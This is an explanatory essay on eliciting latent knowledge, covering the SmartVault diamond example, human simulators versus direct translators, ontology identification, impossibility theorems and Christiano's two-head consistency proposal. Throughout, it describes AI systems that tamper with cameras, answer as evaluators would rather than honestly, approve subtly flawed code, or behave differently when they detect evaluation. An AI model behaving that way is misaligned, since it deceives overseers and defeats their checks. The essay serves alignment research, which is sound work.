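# Telling observationally equivalent worlds apart in AI training: consistency checks and ontology identification

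## Two worlds that give the human the same evidence

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot observe directly, called latent variables. The problem is hard because two worlds can differ in important ways and still give people the same observations. For example, a camera may show a diamond in a vault either because the diamond is there or because a thief has taken it and left a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. These two worlds are observationally equivalent, so a person who trains an AI by marking its answers will mark the same answer right in both.

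Researchers have therefore looked for training signals that go beyond such marks. Some proposals penalise an AI for giving inconsistent answers. Others penalise it for using a lot of computation to produce an answer, or try to strengthen the human judge through amplification (AI assistants answer parts of a question) or debate (two AIs argue for opposite answers). Each proposal is meant to favour an AI that reports its own picture of the world over one that predicts what a person would believe and reports that.

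### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In it, a building full of sensors and actuators, called a SmartVault, guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators against a clever robber, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose forecast scores best.

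The diamond affects that loop only through the picture. If a sequence of actions swaps the diamond for a fake, or slides a screen in front of the lens, the predicted video can look as good as if the actions had stopped the robber. Events like these, which make the observations misleading, are called tampering. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Even if the photograph doesn't fool the AI, training pushes it toward helping the thief, because it gets good ratings whenever the picture looks right.

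More cameras help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but are unwilling to depend on them. They argue that a system that plans well enough may get around any fixed set, and that an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault is in an unstable position. They count a human inspector as one more sensor, which the SmartVault could defeat in the worst case by incapacitating the inspector and writing the inspector's report.

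The predictor may offer a way to tell the two worlds apart. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has taken it, the predictor has to compute somewhere that there is now a screen in front of the lens. It knows about the theft only in the sense that some feature of its computation correlates with the theft and improves its forecasts. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and learns to answer questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

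A reporter could learn to be either a direct translator or a human simulator. The direct translator is the intended result, and it puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the matching human category. Researchers worry that the reporter will instead become a human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The human simulator is right wherever that person would be right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under a range of standards of oversight, still describes the problem in these terms.

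### The same story in symbols

Christiano has also written the two reporters down as formulas, which makes it easier to see where they part. A person's model of the world is W = (S, P, Ω, O), where

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, as a person would describe them;
- P is a probability distribution over those histories, that is, what the person expects before looking;
- Ω is the set of possible observations, for instance all possible videos;
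- O is a function from S to Ω that gives, for each history, the video it would produce.

The AI has a model of the same form, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It has its own histories and expectations but shares Ω with the human, because both look at the same footage. A function Answer(q, p) takes a question q and a probability distribution p over human histories and returns a plain answer. The correspondence c from S′ to S maps each history in the AI's terms to the history in human terms that describes the same events.

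Given footage ω, the direct translator returns

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

It takes the AI's beliefs about its own histories, updated on the footage, carries them over into human terms with c and reads off the answer. The human simulator returns

Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

which is what an ideally careful person would say after seeing the same footage. There is no c in that formula. It does imply a map of its own, though. Take a history s′ in the AI's terms, generate the video it would produce, and work out what a person would infer from the video:

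c∗(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

This indirect map, c∗, takes the AI's histories to the human's only through Ω, so it must send any two histories that give the same video to the same place. Suppose REAL′ is the AI's history with the diamond in place and FAKE′ is its history with a perfectly hidden theft. The correspondence c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while c∗ sends both to the same distribution, with nearly all of its weight on REAL. More computing power would not fix this, because the video does not show the difference between the two histories.

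A suitable c may not always exist. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise way to specify it. Their intuition is that the AI's model and the human's both forecast well because each corresponds to reality, so one could go from the AI's model to reality and from there to the human's.

### What the two reporters answer

An invented example puts numbers to this. Assume just two histories, a safe diamond and a perfectly hidden theft, and assume that both are certain to give the same video. Before watching, the person puts the chance of the theft at 0.001. The AI puts it at 0.98, because it understands the plan that the SmartVault is carrying out and the plan ends with the diamond outside. For the person, Bayes' rule gives

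0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1) = 0.001,

and for the AI

0.98 × 1 / (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.98.

When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the human simulator answers yes with 99.9 per cent confidence and the direct translator answers no with 98 per cent confidence, and the video doesn't change either answer.

The person's 0.001 is reasonable, since hidden thefts may be that rare across vaults in general. But the search procedure selects plans whose videos look good, and a perfectly hidden theft produces a perfect video, so the plans the person sees are not a representative sample.

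If the screen slips so that its edge shows, the video is one that a safe diamond never gives. Both chances of theft go to 1, and both reporters answer no. Because the reporters agree in the cases a person can judge, marking their answers does not tell them apart. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if every mark in training is correct.

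An honest answer here is one that matches the AI's beliefs, which can be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model, and truthful if it is true. In the example, if the probability of 0.98 is well calibrated, the direct translator is wrong one time in fifty. If a robber fools both the human and the predictor, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe.

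### Two grades of equivalence

"The same observations" can mean two things, which call for different remedies. Two worlds are equivalent for the observer if the observations contain evidence that separates them but this person currently fails to find it. They are equivalent in the evidence if no analysis of the available observations could separate them.

A hacked camera can make two worlds look the same to an observer even when the available evidence distinguishes them. Suppose, as Christiano and colleagues do, that the SmartVault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and designs a break-in that exploits number 9. An observer reviewing the video and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that all is well. Someone who checked all hundred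 would have found evidence of the break-in.

Missing knowledge can have the same effect as missing time. An AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human has discovered. A person could then study the AI's actions for years without working out what they do, though someone who learned the physics would see it. Friedl and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a drone streams all its LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a person who cannot interpret them. In the extreme case of encryption, an observer who sees only the ciphertext might need exponential time to recover the text, so the evidence exists but has no practical use.

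To be equivalent in the evidence, two worlds must produce the same records under a correct account of how the records arise. The safe diamond and the hidden theft in the invented example meet this condition if the person has only the video. They no longer meet it if the person also has the action sequence, as people in the SmartVault story do, because anyone who understood the plan could tell from it that the diamond was stolen. Equivalence therefore always depends on which observations are available, and a new instrument can change it. For example, astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Any two positions for the planet that fitted those irregularities equally well were equivalent in the evidence until September 1846, when Johann Galle used a telescope to correct the calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues use this case to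 show how a latent variable can become observable, and they treat the telescope as one more input to Galle's decisions.

An AI can know which of two worlds it is in, even when the person's evidence fits both, if it has inputs that the person lacks or starts from better expectations, as the AI with its 0.98 does. If it has neither, it can honestly give only the odds. The practical difference between the grades is that better human judgement, with or without AI assistants, can in principle separate worlds that are equivalent only for the observer, but not worlds that are equivalent in the evidence. For those, a training signal that favours the true answer has to draw on something other than a closer look at the observations.

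### When the concepts differ

So far c has been easy to write down, but it is harder when the AI's concepts differ from ours. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. A person who thinks in rigid objects can say how many of them are in a bag. An AI that represents the world as atoms may have no concept of an object, so c has to group the atoms into objects. Or a person may treat "sick" as a basic condition that comes and goes unpredictably, while the AI tracks which bacteria live in whose lungs. Here c discards the details about the bacteria and keeps only the fact that Alice is sick. Some states also have no clean translation. If Alice carries a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, the human ontology doesn't determine whether c should map this state to "sick".

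Christiano and colleagues use tidy physical examples such as atoms mainly as a mental picture. They worry most about mismatches so messy that a person could not describe the AI's concepts as higher-level or lower-level than our own, or perhaps as concepts at all. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the right correspondence between two different ontologies. *ARC's first technical report*, the note in which the Alignment Research Center announced the ELK work, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

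The ELK report cites de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) as the first account of this problem known to its authors. De Blanc asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the ontology in which the goal is defined. For example, an agent taught classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, and understand temperature as the movement of atoms, but its new quantum ontology may contain no atoms. De Blanc proposed a map φ from new states to old ones. If U gives the value of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s. He chose φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model would predict the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible.

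De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends to the ends and split the middle cell almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two inner cells of the old corridor, so the goal carried over as hoped. The three inner cells of the new corridor look identical to the agent at any one moment, but the method could still place two of them because a step to the left or right from each leads somewhere different. The test shows that structure can help distinguish states that look the same, but the world was very small, and de Blanc himself considered the method ad hoc and computationally unworkable for large ontologies.

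Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, set the related exercise of specifying an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a clear physical definition (carbon atoms, each bound to four others). His Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* explains that we may still not know how to find diamond inside the agent's representation of the world. Asking for pictures of diamonds does not solve this, since the agent can take over its own webcam and show it pictures.

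### Why corrupted observations come first

When the AI's concepts do not match human concepts, the correspondence between them may throw away something important, or the reporter may bypass it and answer from misleading footage. Christiano tentatively considers the second problem much more urgent, because events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. Imagine an AI that builds tiny machines for which humans have no concept. If the machines hurt anyone, an honest reporter can say so, because "hurt" is a human concept. If they instead tilt apparently random events in people's brains so that humanity chooses to make more paperclips, the tilt is still a pattern in events that people can describe, even if nobody could follow how the machines produce it. He also expects that people who stay safe and keep thinking will eventually learn the AI's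 concepts.

Corrupted observations leave no such second chance, because a human simulator reports that people are safe when they are not, and no one sees the consequences that should raise the alarm. Searching for the best-looking outcome makes this worse. A forged record can show more security than any real vault could provide, so the search will tend to find the forgery. Ranking the two worries this way assumes a direct translator, because alien concepts are tolerable only as long as the answers about familiar things are honest.

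Christiano and colleagues restrict ELK to questions that already make sense to the person asking and that have an unambiguous answer for someone who understood what had happened. If cameras show healthy people going about their lives, the reporter should be able to distinguish the ordinary explanation from cases where the camera is filming a moving picture, the people are automata, or tiny computers control some of their neurons. It doesn't need to explain how any of this works. Christiano and colleagues add that each of these cases looks normal only because someone has gone to some trouble to make it look that way.

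The restriction does not remove every hard case. Their example is a society that explains influenza by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill with influenza after a party, "miasma was present" is roughly the right answer in that society's terms. If someone poisoned the guests, the same ten people fall ill but the answer is wrong. They would not count a failure here against a proposal, because the idea of miasma can't support unambiguous statements.

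Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share a single set of variables, which eliminates ontology mismatch. Their impossibility result holds under that assumption, so sharing variables would not by itself rule out the human simulator.

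## What feedback on answers can and cannot settle

The simplest way to train a reporter is to ask it only questions that people can answer reliably, and reward it when its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues imagine letting a weak AI run the SmartVault's actuators, so that people can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow what it does.

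This hope has some basis, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that may be the easiest way for a reporter to get the answers right. In his post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this. His example is an AI that buys a stock because it predicts a merger. He wants training on ordinary questions to produce an AI that mentions the merger when someone asks.

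### Why both reporters get the same marks

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. When the human labels a case correctly and the predictor understands it, the direct translator gives the true answer, and the human simulator gives the human's answer, which is also true. The two reporters therefore have the same loss on every such case. Adding more such labels doesn't change this, so they can't determine which reporter training produces.

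If anything, the human simulator fits the procedure better, because the labels come from a person who watches a video and draws a conclusion, and the human simulator reproduces that process. Christiano and colleagues say it is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels.

Changing how answers are scored doesn't help much either. Developers could have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, instead of training the reporter to match human answers. The reporter could then learn to give whichever answer people would pick. Christiano calls any policy of this kind the instrumental policy, because it answers well only as a means to a low loss. It fails wherever people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, whatever form their feedback takes.

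In their example of the hundred software vulnerabilities, Christiano and colleagues also consider taking the labels from the human operator, who knows which vulnerability the break-in exploited. A reporter that copies the observer now gets some cases wrong, while the direct translator gets them right. But a different bad reporter still scores as well as the direct translator. It reasons as well as it can with human concepts and checks for every trick that a person could have thought of. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor misses it too, and in those cases the direct translator is also wrong. The two reporters' answers differ only when the SmartVault exploits something that no person knows.

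### When the labels contain mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that every label is correct. If a person mistakes a fake diamond for a real one, training penalizes the direct translator for saying the diamond is fake and rewards the human simulator for repeating the person's mistake. Only mistakes that the reporter can predict have this effect. If a tired labeller presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict the error, so neither gains an advantage on average.

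How predictable people's mistakes must be before feedback favours the human simulator depends on whether the reporter gives single answers or probabilities. Suppose people mislabel 30 per cent of the clips filmed in fog, and the reporter can recognise fog. If it must give a single answer, the true one still matches the label 70 per cent of the time, so the human simulator also gives the true answer and gains no advantage. If it gives probabilities instead, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, the human simulator puts 70 per cent on the true answer and has an average loss of 0.61. A direct translator that is 99 per cent sure of the truth has an average loss of 1.39, so feedback favours the human simulator even though most of the labels are correct.

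Training an AI to imitate human answers exactly creates a further problem, even when every label is true. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that an AI that has to match the human's wording needs a fairly good understanding of how the human thinks.

Christiano and colleagues think these problems are easier than the tie, and they suggest several repairs. One is a more forgiving loss, in which the developers generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and penalise the answer only if it is unambiguously worse. An honest answer should almost never lose such a comparison, however it is worded. This loss is harder to apply to forecasts, because a reporter that gave the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the room was not unambiguously wrong if the diamond does stay. They therefore suggest asking about one sampled course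 of events at a time, in which the diamond is either there or gone.

Developers would also train an AI critic to point out how a human label might be mistaken. The labeller can then withhold judgement in doubtful cases, which does little harm as long as enough confident labels remain. The error rate that developers can tolerate depends on how much data they need. Getting a billion labels without a single mistake requires an error rate of around 10⁻⁹, but if the reporter can learn from 10,000 labels, any rate well below one in 10,000 is enough. If a handful of bad labels were enough to make training favour the human simulator, those labels should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in cases where the two reporters disagree. Developers could look for labels with such an effect and correct or discard them.

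At best, all of this restores the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator, because removing the mistakes takes away the human simulator's advantage without giving the direct translator one. This is why Christiano and colleagues put data errors in an appendix and spend most of their report on inductive bias. If training already favoured the direct translator, it would still do so despite a small number of mistakes.

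### The problem as a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument about equal marks into a theorem. They state it using causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision as nodes joined by arrows. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for its reward. Arrows into a chance or utility node show what it depends on, while arrows into a decision node show what the agent can see when it chooses.

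For example, suppose an AI reports the weather Y in a distant valley using a satellite reading X that depends on Y. The AI sees X and a question Q, such as "is it raining in the valley?", and gives an answer D. Its reward U depends on whether D is right. If the developers have a weather station in the valley, they can observe Y and compute the reward directly from D and Y. If they have no station, Y is latent, and they can't compute a reward that depends on it directly. They have to add an evaluator, which makes its own best guess E about the valley from whatever it can see, and reward the AI when D equals E.

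The theorem needs a few more definitions.

- A policy is a rule that takes what the agent sees and returns an answer.
- A distribution is one version of the environment, with its own probabilities. In one the valley may be dry, for instance, and in another the satellite may be faulty.
- An agent supplies a policy for every distribution. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal in each of them.
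- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on observable variables, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained one.

A solution to ELK is then a training strategy that produces a robustly capable agent which answers honestly, including about latent variables.

### When correct marks do reward honesty

An honest answer is the agent's best guess, and it can be false for more than one reason. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with football referees who have to call offside. One relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, he honestly makes a false call, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest, but his false call comes from a bad model of his situation.

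If the agent's observations determine the answer, and the agent is capable enough, both gaps close and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent can perform nearly optimally across many changes to its environment only if it has a nearly correct causal model of that environment. If the agent's regret is δ, meaning its expected reward is δ less than the best policy's, then its probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most Cδ for some constant C. Because the observations determine the answer, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess.

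Rewarding truth also encourages honesty in an agent that can't be sure of the answer. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a point for each correct one. If he thinks his linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, he expects 0.99 points per call from following them and 0.01 from contradicting them. He therefore maximises his expected score by reporting his best guess, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

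Friedl and colleagues want an AI that answers honestly after training, when no reward follows and nobody can check. Training rewards therefore matter to them only through the kind of agent they produce. Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing what they know, but their methods are not enough here because they rely on delivering the reward every time. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object each time.

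### The theorem and how the proof works

One impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that is never wrong on the training distributions but wrong on at least one distribution outside them. Training rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's verdict. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator is the same as a human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

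Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that judges whether pieces of computer code are correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and on the training code the engineer is always right. Two different goals fit this training:

U = 1 if D is the best guess about whether the code is correct, and 0 otherwise;

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

The first goal rewards judging the code correctly, and the second rewards agreeing with the engineer. On the training code, both goals reward the same answers, so any policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.

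An agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues Ũ everywhere gets full marks in training. Suppose it then receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent can find the flaw but knows the engineer would pass the code, so it answers "correct". That answer earns 1 under Ũ and 0 under U. An honest agent with the same model of the world would also get full marks in training, but it would answer "incorrect" here. A training strategy that ranks the two agents equally may return either.

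A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth in some training situation, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The hypothetical fog clips would meet this condition if people mislabelled more than half of them. Mistakes of this kind make dishonesty certain among the most capable agents, rather than just possible, as it is with perfect feedback.

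### How much the assumptions carry

Much of the impossibility theorem's conclusion follows from assuming that training is "indifferent", meaning that it may return any agent that gets full marks. If at least one such agent is dishonest, nobody can rule out a dishonest result. The proof shows that a dishonest agent with full marks always exists under the stated conditions, even without bad labels. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers have the same variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one variable, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. They describe the last assumption as overly optimistic. All three assumptions make the developers' task easier, so none of them can explain the failure.

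Indifference is harder to accept. The argument for it is that the training data contain only situations, policies, observations and rewards, so two agents that behave alike on the training distributions produce the same data. But a training run starts from a particular network and changes it in particular steps, and those steps may be much more likely to produce one agent than the other. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know: as far as they can tell, the algorithm may return either agent. Under that reading, the theorem rules out a guarantee of an honest agent but doesn't establish how likely one is, and the probability could be as high as 999 in 1,000 or as low as 1 in 1,000.

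To improve their odds, developers can look for a training strategy that treats translation and simulation differently. They might reward the agent partly for its internal computations, or find reasons to think that training favors translation. They could also try to eliminate the evaluator's errors, because simulating the evaluator would do no harm if it were right in every case the AI will ever meet.

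The positive result about honest and truthful policies is limited to environments in which the agent makes one decision that affects only the reward, and it holds for almost all of them. A reporter that only labels recorded clips might meet this condition, but one whose answers determine which plan the SmartVault carries out does not. The impossibility theorem does not depend on this condition.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly shows that a finite set of tests may fail to settle which hypothesis about a model's alignment is true if the model can pick up cues that it is being evaluated. This result also depends largely on the assumption that some of the hypotheses under consideration agree on every test but differ elsewhere. The assumption is hard to dispute for a large language model, but it doesn't show that those hypotheses are likely.

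*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies on that difference between possible and likely. It proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The theorem does not rule out success, but a model could learn to treat "ideal" as only slightly more careful than the best evaluator used in training, and its training answers would look the same as if it had learned the intended meaning.

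### Worlds that match in everything anyone could observe

In the diamond example, someone standing in the vault could see what the camera hides. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) describes pairs of environments that match more closely. Two environments can agree on everything an agent could do and see in them, but still differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

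A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent in a world it cannot fully see. The world is in some state, the agent acts, the state changes (perhaps partly by chance) and the agent gets an observation. A history is the sequence of actions and observations. Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if every history has the same probability in both, whatever policy the agent follows.

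His small example has two actions and four outcomes, described here with buttons and lights instead of his symbols. An agent presses either the left or the right button, once, and a green or red light comes on. In world A, chance decides the colour separately for each button. In world B, a hidden starting state has already fixed the same colour for both buttons. The table gives the probability of each pair of colours that the two buttons would produce.

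| Left button would give | Right button would give | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| green | red | 1/4 | 0 |
| red | green | 1/4 | 0 |
| red | red | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both worlds, the light is green half the time whichever button the agent presses, so even a million fresh trials with one press each would not tell the worlds apart. But if the agent has pressed the left button and seen green, the chance that the right button would have shown green is one half in world A and 100% in world B.

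People who have only the record of presses and lights cannot grade that answer. An AI might still know the answer from another source, such as inspecting the wiring. Friedl and colleagues limit their theorem to questions about the values of variables and leave questions about causal structure for later work. The two-button example suggests that feedback would help even less with causal questions, because there is never an outcome to check an answer against when the question is about the button nobody pressed.

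Armstrong also defines a stricter relation, counterfactual equivalence. To test for it, he imagines several agents who share their luck, so that any two who take the same action in the same state at the same step get the same result. In world A, one agent could press left and see green while another presses right and sees red. This can't happen in world B, so the two worlds, though equivalent, are not counterfactually equivalent.

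Even this test misses some differences. Armstrong proves that for any fixed number of steps, every environment of this kind has a counterfactually equivalent one in which chance sets the starting state and everything afterwards is determined. World A, for instance, matches a world with four equally likely starting states, one for each row of the table. Asking what each button would have done therefore cannot reveal whether chance settled the colours at the start or when the button was pressed.

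## Requiring the honest answer and the predicted human answer to agree

When two models fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some models over others. Christiano worries that this bias favours the human simulator because the simulator is simpler. A model that forecasts a world with people in it already has to forecast what those people say, so to answer as a person would, it only needs to repeat that forecast. The direct translator needs rules for describing the rest of its world model in human language, and those rules take a lot of information to write down.

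In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to cancel this advantage. The direct translator in effect learns language twice, once in its translation rules and once in its model of the people who speak it. If training fixed the translation rules first, it could infer much of how people speak from them, and this saving would offset the complexity the rules add. Christiano described the proposal as work in progress and doubted that many of its details would last, but his calculation shows how much an agreement check could achieve.

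### Two heads and two stages

The proposal uses one network with two outputs, called heads, that share a world model. The honest head should work as a direct translator. The human-predicting head gives the answer that the world model predicts a person would give. The developers also need a set of questions that they trust people to have answered correctly, so both heads should agree on them.

Christiano describes the learning process in two stages:

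1. The first stage fixes both heads and part of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, on condition that the two heads agree on the trusted questions.

The second stage is like drawing the missing parts at random and redrawing them until the heads agree. If a draw contains people who say "dog" when they see a cat, the heads disagree about a video of a cat, and the draw fails.

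An invented example shows how requiring agreement lowers the bit count. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways to use a tiny vocabulary and only one is correct. A random honest head has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, which is 10 bits because each bit halves the probability and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A random person has the same chance of using the words correctly, so getting both right by drawing them independently takes 20 bits. But if training draws the head first and then redraws the person until the two agree, the person's language adds no bits and the total is 10.

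A model could exploit the same redundancy on its own by storing an instruction to find people for whom the heads agree. It would then have to repeat that search for every question, which would make it extremely slow. Christiano proposes doing the search during training instead.

### Counting the bits

Christiano illustrates the proposal with round numbers. The world model takes N = 1 trillion bits to specify, the honest head 10,000, and the human-predicting head 1,000. With only one head, the direct translator takes N + 10,000 bits and the human simulator N + 1,000. If training is biased toward short descriptions, so that a model of k bits has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, the human simulator starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the direct translator.

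Suppose the first stage of a two-head model specifies both heads and half of the world model, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. If the second stage just added the other half, the total would be N + 11,000 bits, which is more than either one-head model takes.

The agreement condition makes the second stage cheaper. If a fraction f of the possible ways to complete the world model lead the heads to agree, the condition saves −log₂ f bits. Christiano assumes that a randomly completed world model is as likely to contain people who use language correctly as a randomly drawn head is to use it correctly. So f is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the saving is 10,000 bits, and the total is

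(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

One reader argued that the reduction should be 9,000 bits, the difference in size between the two heads, which would leave the total at N + 2,000. Christiano replied that the human-predicting head's 1,000 bits only specify how to look up what a person says, and don't affect how likely that person is to be right.

The new total only equals the human simulator's. A network with two human-predicting heads also has a total of N + 1,000. Its heads agree whatever the people are like, so the condition subtracts nothing. The method therefore removes the honest head's disadvantage without giving it an advantage. Christiano doesn't think a larger reduction is possible. The second stage could always produce agreement by building a copy of the honest head into the world model, so agreement can't be much less likely than that copy.

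Even this tie depends on the trusted questions covering enough of the language. If they were all about cats and dogs, people who misused every other word would pass. It also depends on random world models being fairly unlikely to produce people who speak correctly. Christiano imagines a model that simulates physics from the big bang until language users take over. Correct speakers might then be common, and the heads' agreement would save few bits. He thinks developers can manage such cases by combining the method with amplification, but he leaves that argument aside.

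### From random draws to a neural network

Training a neural network does not involve drawing whole models at random. It adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, and one reader questioned whether counting bits makes sense for such a process. Christiano's answer is to treat training as a search for parameters that fit the data while staying close to their starting values θ₀. Let θ₁ be the parameters after the first stage and θ₂ the final ones. Write L(θ) for the log probability that the network gives to the labels, and C(θ) for the average difference between its heads on the trusted questions. Leaving out constants, training should then maximise

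L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−|θ′ − θ₁|² − λC(θ′)) dθ′,

where λ is a large number that makes disagreement expensive. The integral runs over all the ways the second stage could have gone. It is small when few of them lead to agreement, so the last term favours a θ₁ for which agreement is rare, which is how the saved bits enter the formula.

Recomputing the integral for every θ₁ would be far too slow. Christiano hopes to avoid this by updating θ₁ and θ₂ in turn, much as developers train the two competing networks in a generative adversarial network.

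### Giving the honest head an advantage

Christiano's second step is meant to break the tie by labelling the data in two ways. In the simple process, a person answers questions about what is happening around them. In the complex process, the developers collect camera footage, answers from many people and other records, then work out the right answer as carefully as they can, perhaps with help from AI systems.

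They then build two datasets. The small one contains cases where they believe the simple process gets the right answer. The large one adds to these some cases where the simple process makes a mistake and the complex process catches it. Christiano suggests these extra cases might amount to 10 per cent of the small dataset. The two heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but the main head, whose answers the developers will use, has to fit the large one.

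In the SmartVault, for example, the simple process might be a guard watching one camera, and the complex process a team that also reviews the door logs. If a thief fools the guard but leaves a trace in the logs, the case goes into the large dataset with the team's answer. A main head that predicts the guard's answer gets that case wrong, but one that predicts the team's answer still gets it right, so Christiano needs some other reason for training to prefer the honest head.

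He looks for one in the bit count. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to predict the simple process, 2,000 to predict the complex one, and 10,000 to answer honestly. The table compares the pairs of heads whose main head fits the large dataset.

| Main head | Second head | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
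| honest | predicts complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| honest | honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| predicts complex process | honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| predicts complex process | predicts complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| predicts complex process | predicts simple process | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 (assumed) | more than N + 1,000 |

The pair that needs the fewest bits has an honest main head and a second head that predicts the simple process. The next-best pair predicts the complex process with one head and the simple process with the other. Christiano assumes that this next-best pair saves few bits, because the two processes usually give the same answer and so their agreement is unsurprising. If they agreed in fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random world models, the saving would exceed 1,000 bits, and this pair could need fewer bits than the honest one.

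The result also requires the complex process to be harder to predict than the simple one. Christiano is most hopeful about this when the complex process relies on AI assistants as large as the model being trained. A model can't easily simulate another model of its own size, so it would need a cleverer way to predict what the assistants will conclude. His main doubt is that predicting the simple process efficiently may require similar methods, which would eliminate the difference in difficulty. He calls the whole set of assumptions somewhat heroic.

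The second step doesn't help where the complex process goes wrong. A thief who fools both the guard and the team never appears in the data with the right label. In such cases the developers depend entirely on training having selected the honest head because it is simpler to specify.

### How a human simulator can exploit the check

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, tests the first step in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) by playing both sides of a game. A defender proposes a rule for how training weighs models and a way to build an honest model. An attacker then tries to build a dishonest model that takes fewer bits to specify.

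Hubinger first asks whether honesty really requires anything extra. Any world model with people in it contains information about language, and the translation rules might reuse that information. He considers this plausible but describes two cases where reuse would fail. If the AI models people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to read off what their words mean. If it models their use of language more directly, the model will include their mistakes, which rules copied from it would repeat.

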